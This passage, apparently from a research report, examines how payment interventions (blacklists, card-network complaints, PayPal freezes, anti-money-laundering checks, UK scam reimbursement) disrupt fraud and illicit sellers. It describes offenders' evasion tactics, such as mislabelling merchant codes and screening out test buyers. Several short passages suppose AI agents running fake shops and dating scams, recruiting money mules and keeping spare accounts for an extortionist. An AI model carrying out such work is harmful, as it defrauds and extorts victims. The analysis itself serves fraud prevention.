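The break-even point makes enforcement a race. The defender tries to find the account before it has paid for itself, and the offender tries to have the next one ready. Levchenko and colleagues thought the defender could win at the banks. One test purchase identifies the bank behind a shop, and card issuers could add that bank to a blocklist much faster than the seller could find a new one. They called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community." Later account closures tested their prediction.

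Sales records make it possible to measure how much a domain sells before and after it is blacklisted. In *Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting*, Chachra, McCoy and colleagues (2014) used the leaked databases of two pharmacy programs, SpamIt and GlavMed, which covered $170 million in sales over three years. They compared the sales from SpamIt's domains with when those domains appeared on a popular blacklist that email services use to recognise spam.

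The blacklist caught 88% of about 40,000 domains, most of them within 48 hours. By then the average listed domain had brought in $21 of sales, while a new domain cost between 10 cents and $10 and software could handle the replacement. The domains earned another $147 each after being listed, because the blacklist only moved the emails to the junk folder and some customers went there to find them. About 40% of the sales that came through Yahoo's email service started in a junk folder.

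A stronger penalty that also blocked access to the shop when a domain was blacklisted would have limited sales to $21 per domain. That is still more than the price of a domain, but the program also had to pay for pills and commissions out of it, so the profit would have been much smaller. The larger problem was the 12% of domains that the blacklist missed, which earned about $1,900 each and accounted for 62% of the revenue. A defender can therefore blacklist most of a scheme's domains quickly and still leave most of its income untouched.

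### The cheapest set of refusals

If a scheme has several routes to the money, closing one may achieve nothing. Mathematicians model this kind of problem as a network of points joined by links, with one point for the offender and another for his goal, such as money he can spend. Each link is labeled with what it would cost the defender to remove it. The minimum cut is the cheapest set of links whose removal leaves no route from the offender to the goal.

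Suppose an offender needs one registrar and one bank, and 900 registrars and three banks would serve him. Persuading a registrar to refuse him costs $100, and persuading a bank costs $10,000. Cutting off all the registrars would therefore cost $90,000, while cutting off all the banks would cost $30,000. The banks are the minimum cut, even though each bank costs a hundred times as much to persuade as a registrar.

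Substitutes make the cut more expensive. Each additional willing bank adds $10,000 because the defender has to persuade it too. Once there are ten, cutting off the banks costs $100,000 and the registrars become the cheaper target. A substitute can also bypass a whole stage. If victims will pay in cryptocurrency, a defender who has cut off every bank must block that route too. When all links cost the same to remove, the number of links in the minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that have no link in common.

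Persuading two of the offender's three banks to drop him reduces his sales if each bank limits how much it will process for him. If any one of them could process all of his sales, his income stays the same.

This calculation assumes that the network stays the same after the defender acts. Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2020), in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*, drop that assumption and let the offender add new links afterwards. In one of their small examples, drugs move from a supplier through dealers to users, and the police can remove one user. Under the standard calculation, the best choice is a user who can buy up to four units. But removing that user allows a dealer to take on a new customer, and total sales end up higher than before the police acted. Removing a user who can buy up to seven units works better, because the only new links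 this allows lead to people who are already buying as much as they can.

The increase in sales depends on dealers looking for new customers only near a place where somebody has been removed. A fraudster who is always looking for victims would not gain this way. The paper's more general result, which applies better to fraud, is that removing easily replaced people does not reduce a network's trade, and a plan that ignores replacement can leave far more trade in place than one that allows for it. For the fake shops, the defender has to count the banks that would accept the operator next week as well as the ones he uses now.

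Defenders also seldom know the whole network. Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026), in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, studied drug routes through Central America, where the available data give estimated volumes for 22 regions but not the routes between places. They generated many possible networks that roughly fitted the data and calculated where to intervene in each. Even modest budgets reduced the flow considerably, but the best places to intervene varied a great deal between networks. A single plan designed to work across all the networks did nearly as well as the best plan for each. The simulated traffickers do not react to interventions, but the results suggest that investigators who have identified only some of a scheme's suppliers could sensibly begin with the companies that are important in every plausible version of the network.

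### Dependencies that offenders share

Offenders also buy services from each other. Thomas and colleagues distinguish profit centres, which bring in money from victims, from support centres, which sell other criminals what they need. In their main example, someone advertising imitation handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a specialist. The specialist in turn pays for network connections that hide where the accounts come from, for phone numbers, and for workers who solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

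This division of labour lets a person with some money start a scheme without knowing how to run most of it. It also means that many apparently separate schemes may rely on the same seller. When Russian police arrested the alleged author of the Blackhole software package in 2013, it was behind about 30% of the websites that infected visitors' computers. Other packages soon replaced it. A shared dependency may therefore last only until a competitor copies the product. Targeting the attack frameworks that the NCSC warned about in 2026 has the same limitation, since copies of a discontinued one remained available.

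Thomas and colleagues collected prices for many of these services. A thousand solved CAPTCHAs cost $1 or $2, a thousand Hotmail accounts cost $4 to $30, and renting 800 megabits per second of traffic to knock a website offline cost $10 a month. They found payment much harder to buy and called it a "unique bottleneck." Only 25 banks worldwide supported the 40 leading programs that sold goods through spam.

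The prices come largely from advertisements, and Thomas and colleagues say it was still unclear how widely criminals bought such services. In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues looked for these services on anonymous online markets. Van Wegberg later said the problem seemed less serious than the team had feared. Offenders who do everything themselves rely on fewer criminal suppliers that could be shut down, but they still need a bank.

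### What agents make cheaper

AI agents could do some of the work that offenders have had to do themselves or buy from specialists, such as looking for providers, filling in applications and answering routine questions. They cannot shorten a bank's waiting period, remove its demand for a deposit or make an unwilling bank open an account. This is an inference about which costs are labour, since none of these studies measured how agents affect the cost of replacing a merchant account.

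In the earlier example, suppose that $1,000 of the $5,000 pays for labour and that two of the seven days go into preparing the application. If agents eliminate both, a closure costs the operator $4,000 + 5 × $500 = $6,500 instead of $8,500, and the new account pays for itself in eight days instead of ten. The closure still costs him about 1,400 times as much as the loss of a domain. Agents make less difference to domains, which offenders could already replace automatically in 2014.

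Agents may have a larger effect on the number of substitutes. A person might have time to approach five banks, but agents could approach hundreds and find a few careless ones that the person would have missed. Each careless bank they find makes the minimum cut larger. Mastercard has warned that new businesses are overwhelming early checks, which suggests that banks would struggle with the extra applications. Agents could also keep spare accounts ready, as the extortionist in Anthropic's report did at exchanges and marketplaces, to avoid waiting for a new one.

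Defenders can also use agents to make test purchases, which could identify a shop's bank within days of the shop opening. An account that needs eight days to pay for itself would lose money if the bank closed it after six. But if the operator's own agents doubled his income to $1,000 a day, the account would pay for itself in four days. A bank that waited for customers to report missing parcels would then almost certainly close the account too late to make it unprofitable.

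## What happened when card networks and PayPal cut off illicit sellers?

In late 2011 brand owners and card networks began to close spam shops' merchant accounts in large numbers, which tested the prediction by Levchenko and colleagues. Several of those researchers recorded how the sellers responded. One of the researchers later worked with PayPal on a similar action against people who sell cyberattacks.

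### The five parties to a card payment

Suppose a woman buys $100 worth of pills from a shop she found through a spam email. Besides her and the seller, the payment involves the bank that issued her card, a card network such as Visa, and the seller's acquiring bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe the usual steps:

1. She enters her card number at the checkout, and the seller passes it to the acquiring bank with the price.
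2. The acquiring bank uses the card network to reach her issuing bank, which the first six digits of the card number identify, and asks it to authorise the payment.
3. The issuing bank checks that she has the money. It can also see which bank is asking, in which country, and a code for the seller's type of business, and it may refuse for any of these reasons.
4. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the $100 aside and the seller learns that the order can go ahead.
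5. About a day later, the issuing bank sends the money to the acquiring bank, which credits the seller's merchant account after taking its fees.

If a cardholder disputes a payment, perhaps months later, the acquiring bank is liable for the refund, known as a chargeback, even if the seller has disappeared. Because of this risk, banks charge risky sellers high fees and hold back part of their revenue. An ordinary shop, by comparison, may pay less than 2% of its sales in fees.

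Many sellers never deal with an acquiring bank directly. Some buy a merchant account through a sales company. Others use a firm such as PayPal, which lets small sellers take card payments without their own merchant account.

### From a test purchase to a closed account

The test purchases in *Click Trajectories* identified each shop's acquiring bank. The card issuer's record of a test purchase also contains a number that identifies the seller's account, so an investigator can tell which account to close.

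If the goods are counterfeit, the brand owner can send this evidence to the card network. The network finds the acquiring bank and tells it to act. A bank that does nothing risks fines and could eventually lose the right to provide merchant accounts. Visa increased these fines in 2011 and formally classed online pharmacies as high-risk.

The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), which represents brand owners, has run a shared system for such complaints since January 2012. IACC reports on its *RogueBlock* page that the program has closed over 5,000 merchant accounts and affected more than 200,000 websites, or about 40 websites per account. These self-reported figures don't show how many sellers soon got another account.

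### What sellers did after losing an account

*Priceless* is more informative on that point. The researchers followed 40 affiliate programs for about two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 acquiring banks. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints that brand owners made against the accounts of more than 25 programs.

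In all but a handful of cases, the account targeted by a complaint disappeared within 30 days, but the seller could open another. A program called PharmCash had one account in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011. Both were out of use within two months. PharmCash then opened a new account at each of the same banks, lost those after more complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

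To see whether complaints made a difference, the researchers looked at what happened to later orders from a program once one of its accounts had gone dead. They compared 48 dead accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not:

| What happened next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The next order cleared at the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| The next order cleared at another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
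| No later order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

After a complaint, sellers were much less likely to continue at the same bank, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But nearly four in five could still take a card payment somewhere, so the complaints mostly moved sellers to other banks instead of stopping their sales.

The small rise in failures, from 18% to 21%, comes entirely from software. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 accounts with complaints (38%) led to no further successful order, compared with 8 of 44 without complaints (18%). The 38% is weak evidence on its own, because two fewer failures would have made it 25%. Among pharmacies, failures were less common after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%).

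A failed order might also mean either that the seller had no bank or that it had spotted the researchers, since some sellers had learned to recognise test buyers. The accounts that drew complaints were not a random sample. Brand owners may have picked the larger programs, which could afford replacements.

### The price of moving, and why persistence mattered

A seller who finds a new bank can still lose the money held by the old one. If a program takes $1 million a month by card and its bank holds back 10% for six months, the bank has about $600,000 of the program's money at any time. When it closes the account, it can keep that money to cover refunds and fines. McCoy and colleagues estimate that such losses could exceed $1 million in many cases. The investigator may have spent a few tens of dollars on the test purchase, plus the time needed to pursue the complaint.

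Some sellers had prepared for being cut off. DrugRevenue, the program that had retried an order through two other banks in the earlier study, used accounts at four banks between July 2011 and January 2012. Mailien used one account at a time, which was cheaper, but it could not process the researchers' orders while changing accounts.

One large software company got the strongest results by complaining about every program selling pirated software, and then about each new account those programs opened. A bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect another complaint almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to take them. In late November 2011, one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that all such programs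 had closed.

That was an exaggeration, since at least two continued to sell. The campaign's effect is also harder to isolate because a Latvian bank that several of the programs used was caught up in a banking crisis in the same month. Still, the forum messages and the rise in refused orders suggest that the trade shrank sharply. The pharmacy market was larger and more profitable, and the campaign against it was less thorough. It survived, though one advertiser complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm."

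One complaint costs a seller one replacement, but repeated complaints can close each new account before it breaks even.

### How the sellers adapted

Sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Some phoned new customers to confirm their orders, while others asked for identity papers or a prescription. Real customers disliked these checks. After one program began requiring photo identification, an advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were going through. A few programs stopped accepting new customers altogether, even though repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales at one pharmacy program in an earlier study.

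Others changed what they sold. Two programs that sold software removed the complaining company's products and kept their accounts, since only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents, which fewer customers would recognise.

Sellers also began to mislabel their sales. In 2010 about 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business. After Visa began to treat those codes more strictly, almost half of the payments over eight months in 2011 and 2012 carried a wrong one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months close to 70% did. This undermines the proposal by Levchenko and colleagues that card issuers refuse payments based on their code. But mislabelling breaks the network's rules whatever the goods are, so a bank may close the seller's account without waiting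 for a brand owner to complain.

A market developed to serve the sellers who remained. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes payment companies that specialised in merchants selling counterfeits, screened out suspected test buyers and shared lists of those buyers. By then, each test purchase took investigators more work than it had in 2011.

### PayPal and the sellers of attacks

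The second intervention targeted "booters", services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Customers usually pay a monthly subscription and need no technical skill.

Booters depended on PayPal because they were small. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) found that one booter, Asylum Stresser, earned an average of $2,079 a month, over 99% of it through PayPal. Illicit pharmacies had paid $25,000 to $50,000 in fees and deposits for a merchant account, and even the lower figure was about a year's revenue for Asylum.

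In April 2014 the team began monitoring booters that accepted PayPal. It focused on 23 services whose PayPal payments had worked at least half the time, and after about six weeks it started reporting their accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated, froze accounts and the money in them, and searched for more accounts.

Before the reports, 70 to 80% of the services could take PayPal payments on a typical day. Within a day or two, the share dropped to around 50%. It later fell to about 10% and then varied between 10 and 30%. The average account lasted nearly eight days before the reports and a little over three afterwards. Seven services shut down, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

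The study had no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone, and the team followed the services for only a few weeks afterwards. Some decline was also likely because the team chose services whose payments had been working. But the drop was sudden and started when the reports did, which is hard to explain any other way. Two booters avoided long interruptions by constantly replacing their accounts, and the team found and reported the replacements.

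A customer database leaked after a hack of vDOS, a leading booter run from Israel, gives unusually good evidence on whether closing payment accounts reduces attacks. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) reports that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. PayPal moved against the service in August 2015, more than a year after the first reports on booters, and the database covers the period before and after.

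Citing the researchers' paper, the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2017) reports that revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record. Attacks fell from a peak of nearly 100,000 a month to under 60,000, though the records were incomplete.

In August 2015, vDOS's income through PayPal fell by $12,458 from its average over the previous five months, while its income in Bitcoin rose by $6,360, offsetting about half the loss. In September vDOS brought in $18,167 through other card processors, but they closed its accounts as they found out what it did. That income had fallen to $1,700 by June 2016, and in July customers could pay only in Bitcoin.

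*Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, found that most customers who had used PayPal left and did not come back, and that people who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The earlier booter study also suggested that customers were reluctant to use Bitcoin. At Lizard Stresser, a service that took only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% of registered users ever paid, compared with 15% and 23% at two services that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many of its users may have signed up out of curiosity, but 42 of its 225 support requests asked to pay with PayPal.

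However, vDOS's Bitcoin income must have roughly doubled over the year, from about $9,000 a month, because by the end it had almost no other income. An anonymous commenter on the Krebs article argued that the owners may even have ended up better off, since PayPal had frozen much of what they earned earlier. The commenter gave no evidence, but PayPal did freeze such balances, and the database records what customers paid rather than what the owners kept. The fall in attacks is therefore better evidence of reduced harm than the fall in revenue, though it comes from a single service with nothing to compare it to.

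Police have also seized booters' websites, but over half of those seized in a first wave starting in December 2022 returned, typically within a day (Vu et al., 2025).

### When the payment company has little reason to act

These interventions needed payment companies willing to cooperate, and a company that earns fees from a dishonest seller may prefer not to investigate. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Nuvei, a Canadian payment processor. The FTC (2026) alleges that Nuvei handled over $30 million in payments for Reimage, a technical-support scam, between 2017 and 2023, and stopped only when Reimage itself stopped submitting charges. Nuvei allegedly also served sellers that other processors had dropped for fraud or excessive chargebacks.

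Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million. The proposed settlement, which the FTC published with its complaint, would also require Nuvei to screen its clients and investigate those with high chargeback rates. Acquirers can already do part of this screening by checking whether a new applicant appears in a database of sellers that other acquirers have dropped, as Mastercard (2025) advises.

Card networks have also tightened their own rules. From 24 July 2026, Mastercard requires acquirers to investigate certain suspicious sellers within 72 hours. For sellers in their first six months, one trigger is refunds and chargebacks that together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days, according to *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* by the payment company Checkout.com. Another is reports from two card issuers, each of at least one payment that somebody manipulated the cardholder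 into making. These rules can work without a brand owner or a test purchase, but only if victims notice and complain. In the previous section's example, an account that paid for itself in four days might already be in profit before the 72 hours began.

### Lawful sellers who lose their accounts

Stricter duties give payment companies a reason to refuse anyone who looks risky, including people who have broken no law. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it began publishing American diplomatic cables, though no court had found that it had committed a crime. PayPal said its policy forbade using its service to encourage illegal activity. The companies needed no new law or court order to do this, and supporters who wanted to give by card had few other ways to do so.

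Sellers of adult content have had similar trouble for much longer. *Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) describes how PayPal stopped processing payments for lawful adult material in 2003, and how banks closed the personal or business accounts of several performers with little explanation. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub, the largest free pornography site, after accusations that it hosted videos of child sexual abuse and of assaults on adults. Beebe accepts that the site had served victims badly, and that some had spent years trying to get videos removed. But the paid content came from performers whose identity the site had already verified. By her account, up to 250,000 of them lost income, while the company switched to cryptocurrency and could afford specialised processors.

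PayPal defended its 2003 decision by saying that adult content involved too much fraud. Beebe cites industry estimates that give this some support, with up to 4% of adult-content payments ending in chargebacks, compared with less than 1% for a low-risk business. But she argues that stigma produces some of these chargebacks, for instance when a customer takes advantage of a seller who has little power to object. She also argues that companies like PayPal secure low fees by promising banks a low-risk group of sellers, which makes it cheaper to exclude a whole trade than to judge each seller.

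The defence is reasonable for a company choosing its own risks, but it doesn't justify every refusal. Chargebacks cannot explain the treatment of WikiLeaks, which was collecting donations. A high average chargeback rate for adult content is weak evidence about a performer whose customers rarely dispute a payment. The complaints against counterfeiters were much more precise, because each relied on a purchase that linked a particular account to particular goods.

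PayPal was effective against booters because they depended on it, and its refusals are hard on honest people for the same reason. A booter earning $2,000 a month couldn't afford a merchant account, and neither can an independent performer. The large pornography company and the large pharmacy program had other options.

American policy has recently moved towards protecting lawful customers. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which told federal bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and called for decisions based on individual assessments of risk. A bank could still close a fake shop's account for failing to deliver parcels customers had paid for, but it would find it harder to defend dropping a lawful business because others disapproved of it. The order has less direct bearing on card networks' own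 rules because it was directed at bank regulators.

### Which of these findings apply to agents

The man with the fake shops most closely resembles the sellers in *Priceless*. He needs strangers to pay by card, and Recorded Future reports that merchant accounts are still costly for such operators to acquire. He may have shown the bank a harmless website when he applied, in which case the bank's checks on that site would miss the fake shops. A test purchase avoids this problem because it starts at the site victims see and identifies the account that receives their money, whether a person or an agent built the site.

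But somebody has to keep making test purchases and filing complaints. In the successful campaign, a software company had the legal standing to complain and enough at stake to pursue every account. A retailer whose catalogue the agents copied might do the same. The dating apps in Anthropic's report didn't copy any particular company, so pressure on their payments would more likely come from a regulator, an app store or users who had discovered the deception.

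Agents could take over some of the work of adapting, such as phoning customers or checking their documents. But much of the damage in both studies came from customers who gave up when paying became inconvenient, and agents would not make customers more willing to send a passport photo to a shop they had just found.

Customers give up easily only if they can do without the product. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that the success of another payment method depends on how familiar it is, whether a rival offers something easier, and how much the customer wants to buy. Someone looking for cheap software can shop elsewhere, but a company whose stolen files are about to be published cannot, and it will learn to use cryptocurrency if it decides to pay. A victim who has spent weeks talking with an affectionate persona may also follow instructions to buy cryptocurrency. The vDOS results are therefore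 a poor guide to extortion and long confidence frauds. They are also a decade old, and cryptocurrency has become easier to buy since then.

Spies have no customers to lose, but some attackers buy what they need from sellers who, like vDOS's owners, depend on customers being able to pay them. People who illegally resell access to AI models are one example. If many of their buyers are unskilled and want a quick, familiar way to pay, closing the resellers' payment accounts could deter some of those buyers. It would not affect attackers who use a free framework with an open-weight model on their own computer.

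## How much crime do anti-money-laundering and fraud checks stop?

Closing a scammer's merchant account stops him from taking card payments, but he can still persuade victims to make bank transfers. To receive them he needs an ordinary bank account, as does nearly everyone else who wants to spend the proceeds of a crime. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks to identify account holders, monitor their transactions and report suspicions, mostly after the money has arrived. Fraud controls try to stop a payment before it leaves the victim's bank, and there is better evidence that they work than that AML rules do.

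### From an identity check to a confiscated balance

National AML laws follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an international body. As RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* explains, the task force reviews each country's compliance every ten years or so. Suppose the fake-shop operator collects £40,000 a month in a company's bank account. The rules should then lead to five steps, and he can escape at any of them:

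1. Identification. The bank checks who owns and runs the company. He gets through if the papers are false or belong to somebody else.
2. Monitoring. Software compares the payments with what the bank expects from such a customer, and staff review the alerts. Many small payments from strangers look normal for a shop.
3. Reporting. If the staff are still suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to a national agency. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these in the 2023 financial year, so each one competes with many others for attention.
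4. Investigation. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that about a tenth of such reports in the EU led to further investigation.
5. Freezing and confiscation. Investigators trace the money and have it frozen, and a court later decides whether the state may keep it. By then much of it may be abroad. Eurojust's *Asset recovery, freezing and confiscation* says that the agency, which helps European prosecutors work together, supported 723 cases in 2025 under the EU's rules on recognising other countries' freezing and confiscation orders.

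These losses compound quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. If banks notice 30% of criminal accounts and report half of those, and investigators pursue 10% of the reports and find money in half of those cases, then 0.75% of the accounts end in a confiscation. Doubling the number of reports would not help if the number of investigators stayed the same, because investigators could pursue only 5% of the reports instead of 10%.

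### What the authorities recover

The best-known European estimate is close to that invented figure. According to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*, EU authorities provisionally seized about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds each year between 2010 and 2014, and finally confiscated 1.1%, half of what they had seized. The estimate is old, but Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* shows ministers still discussing a similar rate after the EU passed a new confiscation directive in 2024.

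National totals for confiscated assets can look large but amount to little per case. The Brussels Times' *Record quantity of criminal assets seized in 2025* (2026) reports that Belgium passed €50.9 million to its treasury after direct confiscations in 2025, a record year. Its office for seized assets opened 12,239 new cases that year, so the average was about €4,200 per new case, although some of the money may have come from older cases.

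*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020), the harshest well-known assessment, estimates that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Pol compares about $3 billion recovered worldwide each year with an estimated $3 trillion of criminal income. He puts the cost of compliance at more than $300 billion a year, or over $100 for every dollar recovered.

These figures depend on several uncertain inputs, and Pol calls the data "poorly validated." Nobody can observe total criminal income. If it were $1 trillion instead of $3 trillion, authorities would be recovering 0.3% of it rather than 0.1%, and the share would still be small under any plausible correction. Compliance costs are also hard to separate from what banks would spend anyway to protect themselves against fraud.

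It is much less clear that a small share means failure. Nobody judges a lock by the number of burglars it catches, and AML rules might likewise prevent crimes by making the proceeds hard to use. They may also force criminals to pay launderers, or lead a bank to close an account without waiting for an investigation. None of these effects would appear in a seizure total. On Pol's own figures, the rules would have to prevent roughly $297 billion of crime a year to cover the rest of their cost, which is about a tenth of the criminal income he assumes. (This treats a dollar of criminal income as a dollar of harm, which is too low for some crimes and too high for others.)

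It is unknown whether these checks deter crime. Pol notes that the system has had no specific, measurable targets for reducing crime since it began in 1990, so its supporters cannot show that it deters anyone. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, accept that its effectiveness is hard to measure but consider the American system expensive and apparently "far from effective." Possible deterrence is a reasonable argument against treating 0.1% as the whole effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. It is also fair to criticize the system for still lacking that evidence after more than thirty years.

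### Money mules

A money mule receives stolen money in their account and passes it on, often for another person. Some do this knowingly, while others believe they have found an easy job. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that 12,438 mules were disrupted in 2025, based on its members' data. The industry also runs a schools programme that has warned more than 33,000 pupils about becoming mules.

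Money mules weaken identity checks because they pass them using their real identities. A student who lends out her account has genuine documents and perhaps several years of normal banking. The bank knows who opened the account but not who now decides where the money goes. If the police trace the payment, they find the student. The scammer may also have the first mule send the money on to a second, so that the victim's bank sees only the first account. Better document checks would not stop this, because the customer is genuine and is cooperating with the scammer.

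This also affects how easily an operator can replace a mule. He loses whatever was in the account and has to recruit somebody else, but he doesn't have to pay a deposit or satisfy a card network. AI agents could probably do much of the recruiting by message, but they would still need to find a person willing to lend an account. A bank can close that account once the payments look suspicious, for example if it has never received more than £200 and suddenly gets £9,000 from a stranger and sends it on within minutes.

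### Stopping a payment before it leaves

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, criminals trick victims into making the transfer themselves. British banks have kept comparable records of it since 2020, and UK Finance divides the losses into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as his solicitor, but a criminal gives him different account details. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the person he intended to pay, but that person is the fraudster. The table shows total yearly losses, in millions of pounds, for the four scam types in each group.

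| Year | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee | All APP losses | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220 | 201 | 421 | 175 |
| 2021 | 284 | 299 | 583 | 258 |
| 2022 | 241 | 245 | 485 | 286 |
| 2023 | 198 | 262 | 460 | 287 |
| 2024 | 160 | 324 | 484 | 272 |
| 2025 | 139 | 437 | 576 | 354 |

Redirection losses have halved since 2021, while malicious payee losses have risen by almost half, as we would expect if checks on the payee's name worked. Britain's largest banking groups introduced these checks from 2020, under a system called Confirmation of Payee. A customer types the name of the person he wants to pay, and his bank tells him whether it matches the name on the account. This can warn someone who thinks he is paying his solicitor but has been given another person's account details. It can't warn someone buying from a fake handbag shop if the account is in the shop's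 name.

The name check is not the only possible cause. UK Finance credits advertising campaigns and on-screen warnings for the fall in scams where criminals pose as the police or a bank, and some fraudsters may have moved to other kinds of scam. Most of the fake-shop and dating schemes that agents could run belong to the growing group, so a name check would do little against them.

Delays can work against both kinds. They give staff time to question the payment and the victim time to reconsider. Romance scams give banks several chances to intervene because the average victim makes 9.7 payments. If the payments were all the same size, a bank that intervened after the third would prevent nearly 70% of the loss. In practice it would prevent more, since these scams usually start with small amounts.

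British bank branches can also call the police when a customer seems to be paying a criminal. In 2025 staff made 12,034 such calls, which UK Finance says prevented £58.8 million of losses, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, two customers who had already paid roofers £16,000 returned to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000, and the police arrested the roofers in their van outside. But payments made in branches now account for only about 6% of losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, compared with 52% for mobile banking, where staff cannot see that a customer is frightened.

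### Making banks repay the victims

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who lose money to authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator cut it from a planned £415,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. Firms can refuse customers who were seriously careless, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country had made such repayments compulsory.

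Repaying a victim takes nothing from the thief, so the rule can reduce crime only by giving banks an incentive to stop payments. That incentive was new mainly for receiving banks. Many large banks already repaid their own customers under a voluntary code, but hardly any firm paid for stolen money that arrived in its customers' accounts. A bank with many money mules among its customers could therefore leave the cost to others.

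Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compared scams in the first year under the rule with those between April and December 2023. It collected data from payment firms that handle 95% of transfers on Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. These were its main results:

| Measure | Before | After |
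|---|---|---|
| Value of scams | Baseline | 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses repaid | 54% | 65% |

The repayment rate looks higher in official statistics, which show that victims recovered 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months (PSR, 2026). That figure excludes claims that banks judged ineligible, whereas the 65% includes them.

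The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier could not compare banks with and without it. Frontier instead compares how much the rate of scam money fell at different receiving firms. Before the rule, the worst receiving firms took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total transfers, as the best ones. The five worst then cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm told Frontier that the prospect of paying victims led its chief executive to review its controls. The firm added software to score payments, a way to hold risky ones, and closer monitoring of incoming money, and it said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment."

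This is good evidence that receiving accounts were a neglected point of control, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect. Firms with unusually high fraud in one nine-month period would probably have improved somewhat anyway, partly by chance and partly because they had the most room to improve. But fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case the true effect was larger than 21%.

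Many people feared that reimbursement would make customers stop being careful. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, although some banks told Frontier that the standard was difficult to apply. In a January 2025 survey, 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so few people could have relied on it.

### Why the official loss figures went up

The table of yearly losses shows APP fraud rising by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict the findings above. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that it rose a further 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. Frontier attributes the difference to timing, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim made the payment. Someone who invested in a fake fund in 2023 and discovered the fraud in 2025 therefore appears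 in UK Finance's 2025 figures, though the new rule could not have protected them.

Investment scams account for most of the disagreement. In UK Finance's figures, losses to these scams rose from £108 million in 2023 to £221 million in 2025, an increase nearly equal to the net rise in all APP losses. Other APP losses barely changed, from £352 million to £355 million, and they still include international and business payments that the rule doesn't cover. To make its comparison consistent, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. This captured about 80% of the losses but missed many investment scams, so its results provide little evidence on whether the rule reduced them.

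Scams from before the rule will also become a less convincing explanation for rising investment losses over time, and will no longer explain the rise if it is still continuing in 2027. Frontier cites evidence that victims take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. On that basis, a typical claim closed in early 2026 would concern a payment made in the second half of 2024, around when the rule began.

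Some fraud also moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments from personal accounts to accounts abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Which? points to transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes. UK Finance counted 1,646 such scam payments in 2023 and 17,959 in 2025, although they were worth only £9.2 million.

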